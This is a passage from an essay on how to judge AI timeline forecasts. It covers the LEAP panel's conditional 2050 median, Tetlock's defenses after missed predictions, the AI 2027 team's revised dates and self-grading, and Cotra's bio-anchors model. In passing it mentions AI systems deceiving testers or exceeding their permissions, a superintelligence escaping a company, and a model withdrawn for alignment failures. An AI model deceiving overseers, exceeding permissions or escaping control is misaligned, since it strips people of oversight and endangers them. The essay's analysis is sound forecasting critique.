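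It's also hard for a government to avoid probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that governments have to prioritize and don't worry much about alien invasions. Presumably that is because officials think an invasion very unlikely, which is a probability judgment even if nobody writes it down. They favor policies that would help even if the risk from AI were negligible. Some of their readers replied that if nobody can estimate that risk, nobody can be confident that stricter policies are unnecessary either.

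How precise a probability has to be depends on the decision. Suppose a safety rule costs $1 billion and would prevent a disaster costing $100 billion. The rule is worth having if the chance of the disaster is above 1%. If credible estimates run from 5% to 50%, they all support the rule, so the forecasters' disagreement doesn't affect the choice. Estimates from 0.01% to 10% fall on both sides of the threshold, and averaging them into a single figure would hide that the choice depends on which forecasters are right. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning applies most strongly in this second case.

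### The expert panel's 80% and 2050

A June 2026 forecast from LEAP, the expert panel mentioned earlier, shows how a careful distribution can reach readers without one of its conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey held from 20 April to 11 May. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, *if* it does.

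The median expert put the probability at 80%. If it happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median of 2047. The institute's heading leaves out the "if" and simply gives 2050 as the median forecast for AGI. A reader would naturally take that as an even chance of AGI by 2050, but the 20% chance of no agreement before 2100 lowers every figure:

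| Date | Chance, if panelists agree before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| By 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| By 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s, so the heading makes AGI look seven or eight years closer than the answers do. These figures are approximate because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.

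The panel's definition of AGI, which sets a top-tenth standard and a cost limit, is stricter than it looked in Lee's summary. The system must be commercially available and meet the standard in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each. A footnote on the same page instead defines the event as the first year when a commercial system outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This second definition requires better performance on each task but has no cost limit.

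The 80% is the chance that most panelists will agree that AGI exists, not strictly the chance that it will exist, so it also depends on how they read the definition and how cautious they are. A vote does offer a way to settle a question that people might otherwise dispute forever. But according to a summary of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the survey is due to run for three years, so someone would have to reassemble a panel to hold the vote in 2060.

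*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) examines a question that asks what percentage of panelists will say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress matched a slow, moderate or rapid scenario. Someone who expects 30% of them to choose "rapid" has forecast a split vote, which is different from giving rapid progress a 30% chance. The institute revised its report after critics raised this. The institute's 2026 question avoids the problem because "more than half will agree" is a single event.

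The range from 2039 to 2065 may also be too narrow to represent the panel's views. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that across all questions in the early surveys, about half of the variation came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. If the published range describes a typical expert, it omits the disagreement. If the split is the same here and the distributions are roughly bell-shaped, a range for the whole panel would be about 40% wider, at around 37 years instead of 26.

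Still, the panel's forecast is much better than "AGI by mid-century". It defines the event, gives probabilities for several dates, and assigns a 20% probability to no agreement this century, so readers can correct the heading themselves.

### Telling a stated distribution from an evasive range

When someone predicts AGI "between 2030 and 2060", the most useful question is how likely they think it is to arrive within those years. If they say 80%, readers can score the forecast. If they call the range a rough guess and won't even say whether AGI is more likely than not to arrive within it, they may be honestly unsure, but they haven't yet made a forecast.

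The probability outside the range matters too, especially the probability of "later or never". Fisher and Severini distinguish people who treat a transformation by AI as inevitable, such as Vinge and Kurzweil, from those like Bostrom who call it likely. They suspect that some people who use the more modest wording still believe it is inevitable. A forecaster who talks of probabilities but can't give one for the transformation never happening probably still believes this.

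A real distribution should also stay the same for different audiences. Ord points out that people who stress the next few years and those who stress the 2030s and 2040s can both be describing the same distribution accurately. A forecaster who quotes the early end to investors and the late end to critics says nothing false, but neither audience learns the forecast. Publishing the whole curve, as Kokotajlo does, makes such selective quoting much harder.

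It also helps to ask forecasters related questions. Anyone who gives 30% to AGI by 2030 should give at least 30% to AGI by 2035 and to any lesser achievement that AGI requires. People who picked a number because it sounded cautious often haven't worked out what else it implies. If someone calls an event 80% likely but won't bet on it at two to one, a reader could reasonably ask why, though the forecaster may just dislike gambling.

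A dishonest forecaster could pass all these checks by inventing a complete and consistent distribution. The checks mainly catch forecasters who haven't committed to anything, which is a more common fault in AI timelines than a carefully constructed lie.

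## Conditions, revised dates and explanations after a miss

A forecaster who publishes a full probability distribution has committed to a forecast, but can replace it the next year. Revisions are often appropriate, since new evidence should change a forecast. But forecasters can also revise to protect a belief from the evidence, and both kinds of revision look similar when they are published. Someone who moves their AGI forecast from 2029 to 2032 may have taken a failed benchmark prediction seriously, or may just not want 2029 to count as a miss.

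Around 1970, the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a test for changes made to a theory after a failed prediction. Popper had wanted scientists to give up refuted theories, but Lakatos pointed out that they rarely do and are often right not to. He described a research program as a hard core of claims that its supporters won't abandon, surrounded by auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. He called an adjustment progressive if it leads to predictions beyond the facts it was meant to explain and some of them come true, and degenerating if it only explains away the failure.

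Astronomy has an example of each. Uranus strayed from the path predicted by Newton's theory, so Urbain Le Verrier assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on it and calculated that planet's position. In 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that spot. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, and Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. Astronomers looked for Vulcan for decades and never found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit without it. Le Verrier proposed an unseen planet both times, and nobody could have known in advance which explanation would succeed. Applying Lakatos's test therefore takes time, and he accepted that a degenerating program can recover.

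Moving an AGI forecast to a later date does badly on this test if the forecaster adds nothing else, because it removes a deadline without predicting anything new. The revision does better if the forecaster also explains what went slower than expected and predicts what should therefore happen next year.

### What experts say after a miss

Tetlock also studied these explanations for his 2005 book on political experts, *Expert Political Judgment*. When events that experts had thought likely didn't happen, he asked them why, and he sorted the answers into seven "belief system defenses". The examples on the right are invented:

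| Defense | After a missed AGI date |
|---|---|
| The conditions weren't met | "I assumed that chip supplies would keep growing" |
| Something from outside interfered | "Nobody could have foreseen the war" |
| Almost right | "The system lacked only a reliable memory" |
| Only the timing was off | "It's still coming, just five years later" |
| Such things can't be predicted | "History is too chaotic for this" |
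| It was the right mistake to make | "Better to warn too early than too late" |
| The unlikely thing happened | "I only said 70%" |

For example, some experts who had expected hardliners to keep control of the Soviet Union argued that the August 1991 coup might have succeeded with more competent plotters.

Any of these defenses can be true. Forecasts made with 70% confidence should miss three times in ten, and the 1991 coup may have come close to succeeding. But the defenses are suspicious as a group because experts used them mainly after misses. Experts whose forecasts came true seldom volunteered that they had almost been wrong.

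Tetlock also measured how far experts changed their minds after a surprise. He had asked them beforehand how likely each outcome was if their own view was right and if the main rival view was right, so he could use Bayes' rule to calculate how much they should change their minds. Collins reports in *Expert Political judgment*, a set of notes on Tetlock's book, that experts who draw on many ideas ("foxes") moved about 59% of that amount. Those who explain most things with one big idea ("hedgehogs") moved 19%, and in some exercises they moved in the wrong direction.

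Suppose an expert is 80% sure of a view, and then an event happens that had a 20% chance under that view and 80% under the rival view. The odds in favor of the expert's view fall from 4:1 to 1:1, so the expert should be 50% sure. An average fox would drop only to about 62%, and an average hedgehog to about 74%.

Many experts also remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they really had.

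### How the dates in *AI 2027* moved

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) complained in *AI 2027* that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague" and set out to be as concrete as possible. In their story, AI takes over programming at a fictional company early in 2027, and superintelligence follows by about the end of that year. They wrote two endings, one in which developers race ahead and one in which they slow down.

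The title of *AI 2027* gives one year, but the team's forecasts were more spread out. According to a note they added on 22 November 2025, 2027 was their modal (most likely) year, and their medians were "somewhat longer". The launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the scenario's date matched Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. Kokotajlo's median had moved by a year by the time they published, but the scenario still used the original date.

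The fullest history is by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. It gives median dates for AGI, in the sense of AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

| When they gave it | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, *AI 2027* published | 2028 | 2031 |
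| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The last row follows a new model of AI progress that the team released on 31 December 2025. The figures in the series are not fully comparable, because Kokotajlo answered a slightly different question in some years. His November 2023 figure, also 2027, was for when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs.

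Three months later, the forecasts moved back toward earlier dates. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his earlier by a similar amount.

In August 2026 the forecast dates moved slightly earlier again. The model had relied on METR's time horizons, which measure AI by how long the tasks it can complete take people. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that it's unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other methods, one based on revenue and one on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The uplift method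 estimates how quickly uplift minus one doubles and extends that trend. For example, if AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast today, two doublings would raise the 0.5 to 2, making them three times as fast.

The team updated again in November, after a report by METR. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi agrees that timelines should be shorter, but puts the chance of an AI that fully automates AI research in 2027 at a little under 50% and says this is lower than the team's estimate.

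### How they graded themselves

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compares the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. It gives each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. It puts the overall pace at about 0.65.

- On SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repairs, the scenario had scores going from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best real score was 74.5%, a fifth of the predicted gain.
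- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario.
- OpenAI's valuation was $500 billion in October 2025. The scenario's leading company had reached that in June.
- METR's time horizons ran at either 1.04 or 0.66 of the predicted pace. The higher figure compares them with a typical run of the team's 2025 model, and the lower one with the graph the team published, which contained an error.

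The lower time-horizon figure seems the fairer grade, since that graph was the forecast readers saw. But Lifland and Kokotajlo report both, and they also chose an averaging method that lowered their score. They averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they considered too many. Averaging the 15 individually would have given 75%, and taking the median would have given 84%. They could easily have argued for either method.

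One of the graders told readers of the blog Second Thoughts that the lowest grade, for uplift, mostly reflects a change of mind about the starting level rather than slow progress since then. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explains that a METR trial published after the scenario found that AI tools had slowed programmers down in early 2025. The team had started from too high a figure, and its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025.

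The scenario was published 33 months before the end of 2027, its date for superintelligence. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the same progress would take about 51 months, so superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029. At 75%, it would take 44 months, until the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect growth in computing power and staff to slow. Adjusting for that, they put the whole takeoff, from automated programming to superintelligence, between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In July 2026 they estimated that the pace was higher than 65%.

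Their grades for the qualitative predictions are less precise. In the scenario, developers "frequently" update their models, and a reader of the grading post objected that nobody had defined "frequently". Another commenter, on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, noticed that benchmarks and revenue got numbers while the claims about whether AI shares human goals stayed "essentially unfalsifiable". This gap is serious because the ending in which everyone dies depends on those claims.

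### The charge of moved goalposts

Critics saw the postponements of late 2025 as a retreat. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus wrote that the country had built its AI policy around a fantasy, and that even Kokotajlo now thought AGI would probably not arrive this decade. He also reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, felt misled. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, relaying The Guardian in *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, told readers that the end of the world was coming later than expected. It reported that the forecast for autonomous programming had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s, and gave 2034 for superintelligence.

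Lifland and colleagues answer that the press compared different things. The old date, 2027, was a most likely year, while the new dates came from a model with typical settings. Those settings were also Lifland's, and he had always expected AGI later than Kokotajlo did. Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, and Lifland's by about three and a half. They deny that they were ever confident of 2027.

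This answer seems right about the numbers, and the charge that the team changed its forecast to avoid a miss doesn't fit the record. Kokotajlo's median was already later than 2027 on the day of publication, and the team moved its dates while 2027 was still more than a year away. In April, the team moved its dates earlier again. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence about a year after full automation of programming, so his new median for the Automated Coder suggests AGI before the end of the decade, and his agreement with Marcus lasted only months.

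The critics' complaint about presentation is stronger. The title *AI 2027* was likely to make the public remember 2027, and readers who learned only the title got a forecast that neither Kokotajlo nor Lifland quite held. The note about the most likely year came seven months after publication, and Lifland and colleagues admit that they hadn't reported their old medians prominently.

The team's forecasts have a mixed result on Lakatos's test. The first belief the team lists as unchanged is that AGI and superintelligence "will eventually be built and might be built soon". This is a hard core in Lakatos's sense, and no observation could refute it. The team can adjust the dates, but it also keeps making new predictions that can fail. In the original scenario, for example, a leading company has $55 billion in annualized revenue at the end of 2026, and AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast.

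The prediction about time horizons is less satisfactory because a wide range of results would look on schedule under one model or the other. If the world were keeping up with the scenario, then under the 2025 model, AI at the end of 2026 would have an 80% success rate on programming tasks that take a person about three working weeks. Under the newer model, those tasks would take a person about a year.

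In November 2026, while Zvi and others were shortening their timelines, Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI was handling much shorter tasks in real work than either *AI 2027* or extended METR trends imply, and that the gap was growing. He based this on data from inside OpenAI and Google. If he is right, the forecasters who shortened their timelines in 2026 revised them in the wrong direction.

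A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* told the team that he would be more interested in changes in their beliefs than in their dates. Lifland replied by pointing to his reasons, such as corrections to the model in July 2025. His reasons also include adjustments he made by hand, which in January 2026 put his date for automated programming a year and a half later than the model's and his date for AGI a year and a half earlier. He explains both, but adjusting in both directions gives a forecaster a lot of freedom, and the adjustments are hard for anyone else to check.

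### Why an honest date can recede

People often joke that AGI is always the same number of years away. That can happen to a forecaster who never changes any belief. Suppose someone gives AGI a constant 5% chance of arriving in each year that starts without it. The chance of still having no AGI after *n* years is 0.95ⁿ, which falls to one half when

*n* = ln 0.5 / ln 0.95 ≈ 13.5.

The median is 13.5 years away. If ten years pass without AGI, the same calculation will again give a median 13.5 years away.

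| Forecast made at the start of | Median date | Chance of AGI by the end of 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Mid-2039 | 64% |
| 2031 | Mid-2044 | 54% |
| 2036 | Mid-2049 | 40% |
| 2041 | Mid-2054 | 23% |

The median moves a year later every year, but the chance that the event happens by a fixed date keeps falling, so the wait does count against the original forecast. A forecaster who kept moving the median and still claimed a 64% chance by 2045 would be contradicting themselves.

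Kokotajlo's record looks a little like this. His median date was about four and a half years away in December 2022 and almost five years away in January 2026. A constant 14% chance each year would have produced nearly the same pattern. But he didn't reason that way, since he kept the same date for two years as the wait shrank, then changed it for reasons he gave.

A fixed date also allows a better test of honesty. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster expects to hold tomorrow. If the forecaster expects that average to be higher or lower, they should change the forecast now. In the example, the chance of AGI by the end of 2045 is 64.2% at the start of 2026. There is a 95% chance that the year passes without AGI, which lowers the figure by 1.9 points, and a 5% chance that AGI arrives, which raises it by 35.8 points. Weighted by their probabilities,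 the two changes cancel out. Readers can therefore sometimes guess the direction of the next change, but they shouldn't be able to predict a rise or fall on average.

A forecaster who moves only half as far as the evidence requires will have to move again in the same direction, so repeated revisions in one direction can be a sign of the sluggishness that Tetlock measured. Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row, from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. Part of this was probably slow updating, though a series of real surprises could also produce such a run, and he wrote in 2022 that he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks. Zvi similarly thinks people should have made many of the November 2026 revisions months earlier. Since April 2025 Lifland's dates have moved both ways, which is more reassuring than movement in only one direction.

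More evidence may not narrow the range. When a reader asked whether another year of data would reduce the uncertainty, the AI Futures Project replied that it should on average, but that signs of slow progress might widen the range. Computing power and staff will grow more slowly in later years, so the remaining probability would be spread over more years.

### Kurzweil's fixed date and his moving one

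Kurzweil has kept 2029 as his date for human-level AI since 1999, through several periods when most researchers thought it absurd. But he has moved his date for when medicine will add at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. In the late 2000s he usually put this about fifteen years ahead, in the early to mid-2020s. In a 2016 interview with Playboy he put it around 2029, and in 2024 he told The Guardian to expect it in the early 2030s.

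The AI forecast is easier to judge because it has a fixed date, 2029. Keeping that date isn't a merit in itself. It is a little odd that a quarter of a century of evidence hasn't moved it at all, and a hedgehog who hardly updates would also have kept the same date. If the forecast turns out to be right, the forecaster will deserve credit for making it, not for leaving it unchanged.

Moving the date isn't dishonest by itself, for the reasons above, and the predicted date did get closer, from about fifteen years away to under ten. But a forecaster who had learned from the missed date could say which treatments had disappointed him and lower the probability for the new date accordingly. Moving the date without doing either is an example of the defense Tetlock describes as "only the timing was off".

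### Finding the input that failed

When a forecast comes from an explicit model, other people can look for the mistake themselves. The best example is the report on "biological anchors" that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains how it worked:

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train an AGI, using several guesses based on biology, such as the computing power of the human brain, and averaging them with weights.
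2. Estimate how fast the computation available to developers grows, from spending, chip prices and better algorithms.
3. Find the year when the second quantity reaches the first.

Cotra's answer centered on the 2050s, which is no longer plausible according to Astral Codex Ten. She had moved her own estimate to 2040 by 2022. With five years of data, other people could then check each input. Her estimates of spending and chip prices were close, so she had more or less predicted the boom in data centers. She did not account for companies training each model for longer. Her large error was in algorithms, which she assumed would get about 30% more efficient a year, when the real figure was about 200%.

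A simple example shows the size of that error. Suppose AGI needs 10¹² times the effective computation of the best system of 2020, and physical computation grows 3.6-fold a year, the rate that Astral Codex Ten takes from the research group Epoch. If algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year, effective computation grows 4.7-fold a year and AGI takes 18 years. If algorithms improve threefold a year, it grows 10.8-fold and AGI takes under 12. Cotra's other errors were smaller but also made her forecast later.

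Cotra made this mistake because she relied mainly on one study of an image-recognition task and then lowered the rate of progress it found. In that study, the computation needed had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 70% a year. She lowered the rate because she thought narrow tasks were easier to improve on than general ones, but later research found faster progress on hard tasks, where more was left to improve. She had written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model and that readers might want to change her assumption.

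None of this would have been possible if Cotra had published only "the 2050s". A critic could have called the date wrong, and she could have answered that new techniques had appeared. Because she published her model, people kept the parts that worked. A complicated model can still look more reliable than it is, and the blogger Nostalgebraist objected early on that hers depended on one or two uncertain numbers. He suspected the wrong number, chip prices, but his general point was correct.

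An explicit model also helps forecasters decide how much one miss should change a forecast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* discusses a survey whose respondents had expected higher benchmark scores than AI achieved that year. It argues that forecasters as a group shouldn't change their views much because of this miss. Someone can expect AGI to arrive late because they expect benchmark scores to rise slowly, or because they think the scores are a poor measure of progress toward AGI. A slow year supports the first reason but has little bearing on the second.

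### When a condition is legitimate

Some forecasts apply only if a condition is met. AI Impacts, for example, has asked researchers when machines will outperform people, assuming that science continues "without major negative disruption". If the condition fails, the forecast remains untested, so a condition can be a useful clarification or an excuse prepared in advance.

The question stopped being hypothetical in 2026, when the leading developers held back some of their work. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026) reported that OpenAI had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) stayed on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026). Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks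 (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, August 2026). In September OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models. It also withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra because of what Zvi calls alignment failures (*AI #188*), but it had released a further version by late November (Zvi, *AI #196*).

Suppose a forecaster wrote in 2025 that AGI would arrive by 2028 "if progress continues as fast as technically feasible". If 2028 ends without AGI, any pause in development would show that the condition failed. But it would have failed even without a pause, because companies always test models before release, obey some laws and run short of electricity. Since the condition is never met, the forecast is unfalsifiable in practice even though it has a date.

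The condition "if no leading developer stops training its largest models for more than six months in total" is much better. People can check it without knowing whether AGI arrived, and the 2026 pauses described so far wouldn't exceed that limit. The forecaster has to state the condition before the miss, because almost any year contains an event that could be blamed afterwards. The excuse should also be proportionate to the delay. A few weeks of paused training might explain why AGI arrived a few months late, but not four years late.

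The forecaster should give a probability for the condition as well. Suppose the chance of AGI by 2030 is 60% without a long pause and 10% with one, and the chance of a long pause is 25%. The overall forecast is then

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10% = 47.5%.

Whether or not developers pause, one of the two conditional forecasts can be scored, and so can the 25%. A forecaster who gives only "60% if nobody pauses" leaves out the information that a reader planning for 2030 most needs. Simon's clause about the rules of chess was a fair condition by these standards, because he stated it in advance and anyone could check it.

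### Warnings that prevent what they predict

People who forecast a disaster usually hope that someone will act to prevent it, so their forecasts implicitly depend on nobody doing so. Before 2000, engineers warned that computers that stored years as two digits would fail at the turn of the century. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. Some people concluded that the engineers had exaggerated, while others concluded that the repairs had worked.

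The quiet New Year in 2000 is consistent with both explanations. Comparing countries gives better evidence. Several, including Italy, spent much less on repairs and also had few serious failures, which suggests that at least some of the spending elsewhere was unnecessary. But engineers who set clocks forward in tests before 2000 could see unrepaired programs fail.

*AI 2027* is partly a warning meant to help prevent the catastrophe it describes, and in one of its endings developers slow down in time. If they do slow down and nobody dies, that outcome won't show whether the warning was right. There would also be no unprotected group to compare with, because a superintelligence that escaped from one company would threaten everyone. Smaller failures do allow comparisons. If the theory behind the warning is right, companies with weaker safeguards should find their AI systems deceiving testers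 or exceeding their permissions more often than companies with stronger ones, provided that both look equally hard for such behavior. Someone who expects a catastrophe could publish now how large a difference they expect, before anyone knows whether developers will pause.

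## Whether forecasting style shows who is credible

Most people who read an AI timeline can't check the model behind it or wait for its date. They can see how the forecaster writes, though, and it is tempting to treat that as a clue:

1. A vague forecast is hard to grade, so people who know little gain from being vague.
2. An exact forecast is easy to grade, so people who know more can afford to make one.
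3. Therefore exactness is evidence of knowledge.

Economists call the argument that exact forecasts show who is credible a signaling argument. In 1973 Michael Spence showed that employers could use a college degree to identify able applicants, even if students learned nothing, as long as able students found the degree easier to get. Exact forecasts can likewise identify forecasters who know their subject only if those forecasters find it easier to be exact than others do.

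Suppose a forecaster gains *R* from the attention an exact forecast brings and loses *L* if it misses. Suppose also that a knowledgeable forecaster misses 40% of the time and an ignorant one 80%. On average, the knowledgeable forecaster benefits from being exact if *R* is more than 0.4*L*, and the ignorant one if *R* is more than 0.8*L*. Exactness therefore helps readers tell them apart only when *R* is between those values. If the predicted date is as distant as 2045, or nobody keeps a record, *L* is close to zero and both gain from naming a year.

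Even where knowledgeable forecasters are more exact than others, exactness may be only weak evidence of knowledge. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20% of forecasters know their subject, and that 60% of those make exact forecasts, compared with 30% of the others. An exact forecast then raises the chance that its author is knowledgeable from 20% to 33%, and a vague one lowers it to 12.5%.

Forecasts can also be exact about different things. One forecaster might define an event precisely and give it a probability spread over forty years, while another names a single year without defining the event, as in "AGI 2027". The argument supports only the first kind of forecast, because the second is no easier to grade than most vague forecasts.

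### Whether vagueness pays

The first premise assumes that ignorant forecasters know they are ignorant. Many don't, and overconfident forecasters have no reason to be vague. Simon and other founders of AI made specific predictions that failed, although they knew more about computers than almost anyone.

The premise also assumes that audiences penalize wrong forecasts more than they reward confident ones. In experiments by Paul Price and Eric Stone (2004), participants compared two financial advisers who estimated the chance that stocks would rise. They tended to prefer the adviser whose probabilities were more extreme than the results justified, and to think that adviser more knowledgeable. With such an audience, a forecaster who knows little would do better to sound certain.

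Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons (2018) tested how people react to uncertain advisers and, separately, to uncertain advice. In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, people rated confident advisers above those who said they were "not sure", but they didn't rate advisers lower for giving a range or a numerical probability. When choosing between two advisers, they more often picked the one whose advice expressed uncertainty. Forecasters who say "30% by 2030" without apologizing for it therefore needn't lose their audience, so fear of losing it is a poor reason to be vague.

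Confidence can also reduce an adviser's credibility once people learn about a mistake. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues (2007) had mock jurors judge two witnesses, and the more confident one seemed more credible at first. After both turned out to be wrong about a detail, jurors preferred the witness who had been less sure of it. If a forecast of AGI in 2045 is wrong, however, nobody will find out for nearly twenty years.

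### Whether people who know more can be exact

Rounding is a good test of the second premise. If a forecaster's 63% means something different from 60%, rounding it should worsen the forecaster's score. Researchers tried this with data from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament that Tetlock helped run from 2011 to 2015, in which thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events. Tetlock and Gardner report that superforecasters lost accuracy when their answers were rounded to the nearest five points. Ordinary forecasters, they report, lost little even with rounding to the nearest twenty.

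Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2018) took 888,328 forecasts from the project and rounded each probability to fit the broader categories that intelligence analysts express in words such as "likely". Rounding consistently reduced accuracy, and the loss didn't depend on extreme probabilities, very short deadlines or one scoring rule.

Rounding forecasts reduces accuracy only slightly on average if there are enough categories. If a calibrated forecaster's beliefs are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, replacing each with the midpoint of one of seven equal bands adds (1/7)²/12, or 0.0017, to an average Brier score of 0.167, an increase of about 1%. With only three bands, such as "low", "medium" and "high", the increase is about 6%. The worst cases lose much more information than the average suggests, because forecasts of 1% and 10% can fall in the same band even though one risk is ten times the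 other.

These results show that replacing a skilled forecaster's exact number with a word loses information. They don't show that people who volunteer exact numbers are skilled, because everyone in the tournament had to give a number.

Knowledgeable people also have reasons to be vague. An engineer at an AI company, for example, may not be free to say what the next model can do. Someone who understands AI well may conclude that nobody can know the date. That person should give a wide distribution, even though naming a single year would make them look more knowledgeable.

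### What good forecasters write

Tetlock's 2005 book on political experts has the best-known results on thinking style. He collected about 82,000 probability estimates from 284 experts, who also answered a questionnaire on how they reasoned. Those he called foxes, who drew on many ideas, were better calibrated than those he called hedgehogs, who relied on one big idea, and better at telling what would happen from what wouldn't. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range questions in their own specialties, perhaps because they knew more arguments for their big idea there. The experts whom journalists consulted most tended to be less accurate.

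Tetlock's foxes forecast better than other experts, but they did not beat simple statistical extrapolation. Tetlock also measured their style with a questionnaire, and readers of a newspaper column don't have the columnist's answers to one.

In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020), Shi Zong, Alan Ritter and Eduard Hovy studied the reasons people gave for their forecasts on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, and financial analysts' reports on company earnings. They measured features such as readability, emotion and expressions of uncertainty, and found that a model using only the text could predict who was skilled. On Good Judgment Open, the better forecasters tended to express more uncertainty and refer more to the past.

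The better forecasters did not use fewer softening words, which suggests that such words don't always indicate evasion. But everyone on the site also gave a probability, and "perhaps" beside a forecast of 35% helps explain the number.

Christopher Karvetski and colleagues (2022) compared the reasons people gave for their forecasts in several tournaments, with participants ranging from casual online workers to superforecasters. The top forecasters more often weighed opposing considerations. They also more often used comparison classes, which are sets of similar past cases that show how often something happens. Training and teamwork improved accuracy and made other people's reasons more like those of the top forecasters.

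Choosing a comparison class for AGI is much harder than choosing one for an event like a president losing office. No past technology has replaced most human work, which suggests a low probability, but AI has mastered many tests that people expected to last for years, which suggests a higher one. Two forecasters who choose different comparisons could imitate the style of a superforecaster equally well and reach opposite conclusions.

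### How far the results carry over

Questions in these tournaments usually have answers within about a year. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could judge events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. This is a large advantage, but a ten-year AI timeline is about 12 times as long as 300 days, and nobody has shown how much of the advantage remains over ten years.

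AI timeline forecasters are also harder to compare than tournament forecasters, because they usually answer one big question, often with different definitions, and get no result to learn from. In the existential-risk tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no relation to views about the risks by 2100.

Ajeya Cotra's record shows how a forecaster's accuracy can vary with how far ahead they look. She came third out of 421 people in a survey of forecasts for 2025, according to Epoch AI. Her 2020 model of AGI was also careful and exact, but according to Astral Codex Ten, its date was about twenty years too late. She is only one forecaster, and AGI hasn't arrived, so the date can't be fully checked yet. Still, her record suggests caution about inferring a good long-range forecast from a good year.

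Luu is more hopeful about long-range forecasts, because some people in Luu's comparison seem to have predicted accurately further ahead than Tetlock's experts did. Luu suggests that they had deeper expertise and easier questions. Predicting in 1980 that computers would keep getting smaller and faster meant judging whether a trend would continue, while the Arab Spring depended on a series of coincidences that nobody could have predicted. Forecasting AI timelines involves both kinds of question, since computing power follows a trend but the discovery of a missing idea may not.

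### What went with accuracy in Luu's comparison

Luu began with a list of well-known futurists and found that all had poor records. Patrick Dixon, the most accurate of those whose predictions were concrete enough to score, was right 10% of the time. Luu then added several people remembered for good predictions. Luu says this selection was biased, but it allowed a comparison of methods.

Accurate forecasters tended to know their subject deeply and to study their own mistakes seriously. The programmer Steve Yegge, who worked at Amazon and Google, made nine predictions in 2004. Luu scores them 4.5 out of nine as written, and seven or eight if getting the direction right is enough. Yegge thought people were being too generous and gave himself a lower score. By contrast, the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had predicted mass famine in the 1970s, changed the text to "1970s and 1980s" and later denied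 having made predictions at all.

Studying other people's mistakes didn't help as much. The physicist Gerard O'Neill wrote at length about where earlier futurists had gone wrong, and concluded that they had underestimated space travel. He therefore expected many space colonies by about 2010. Luu found that none of O'Neill's checkable predictions were correct.

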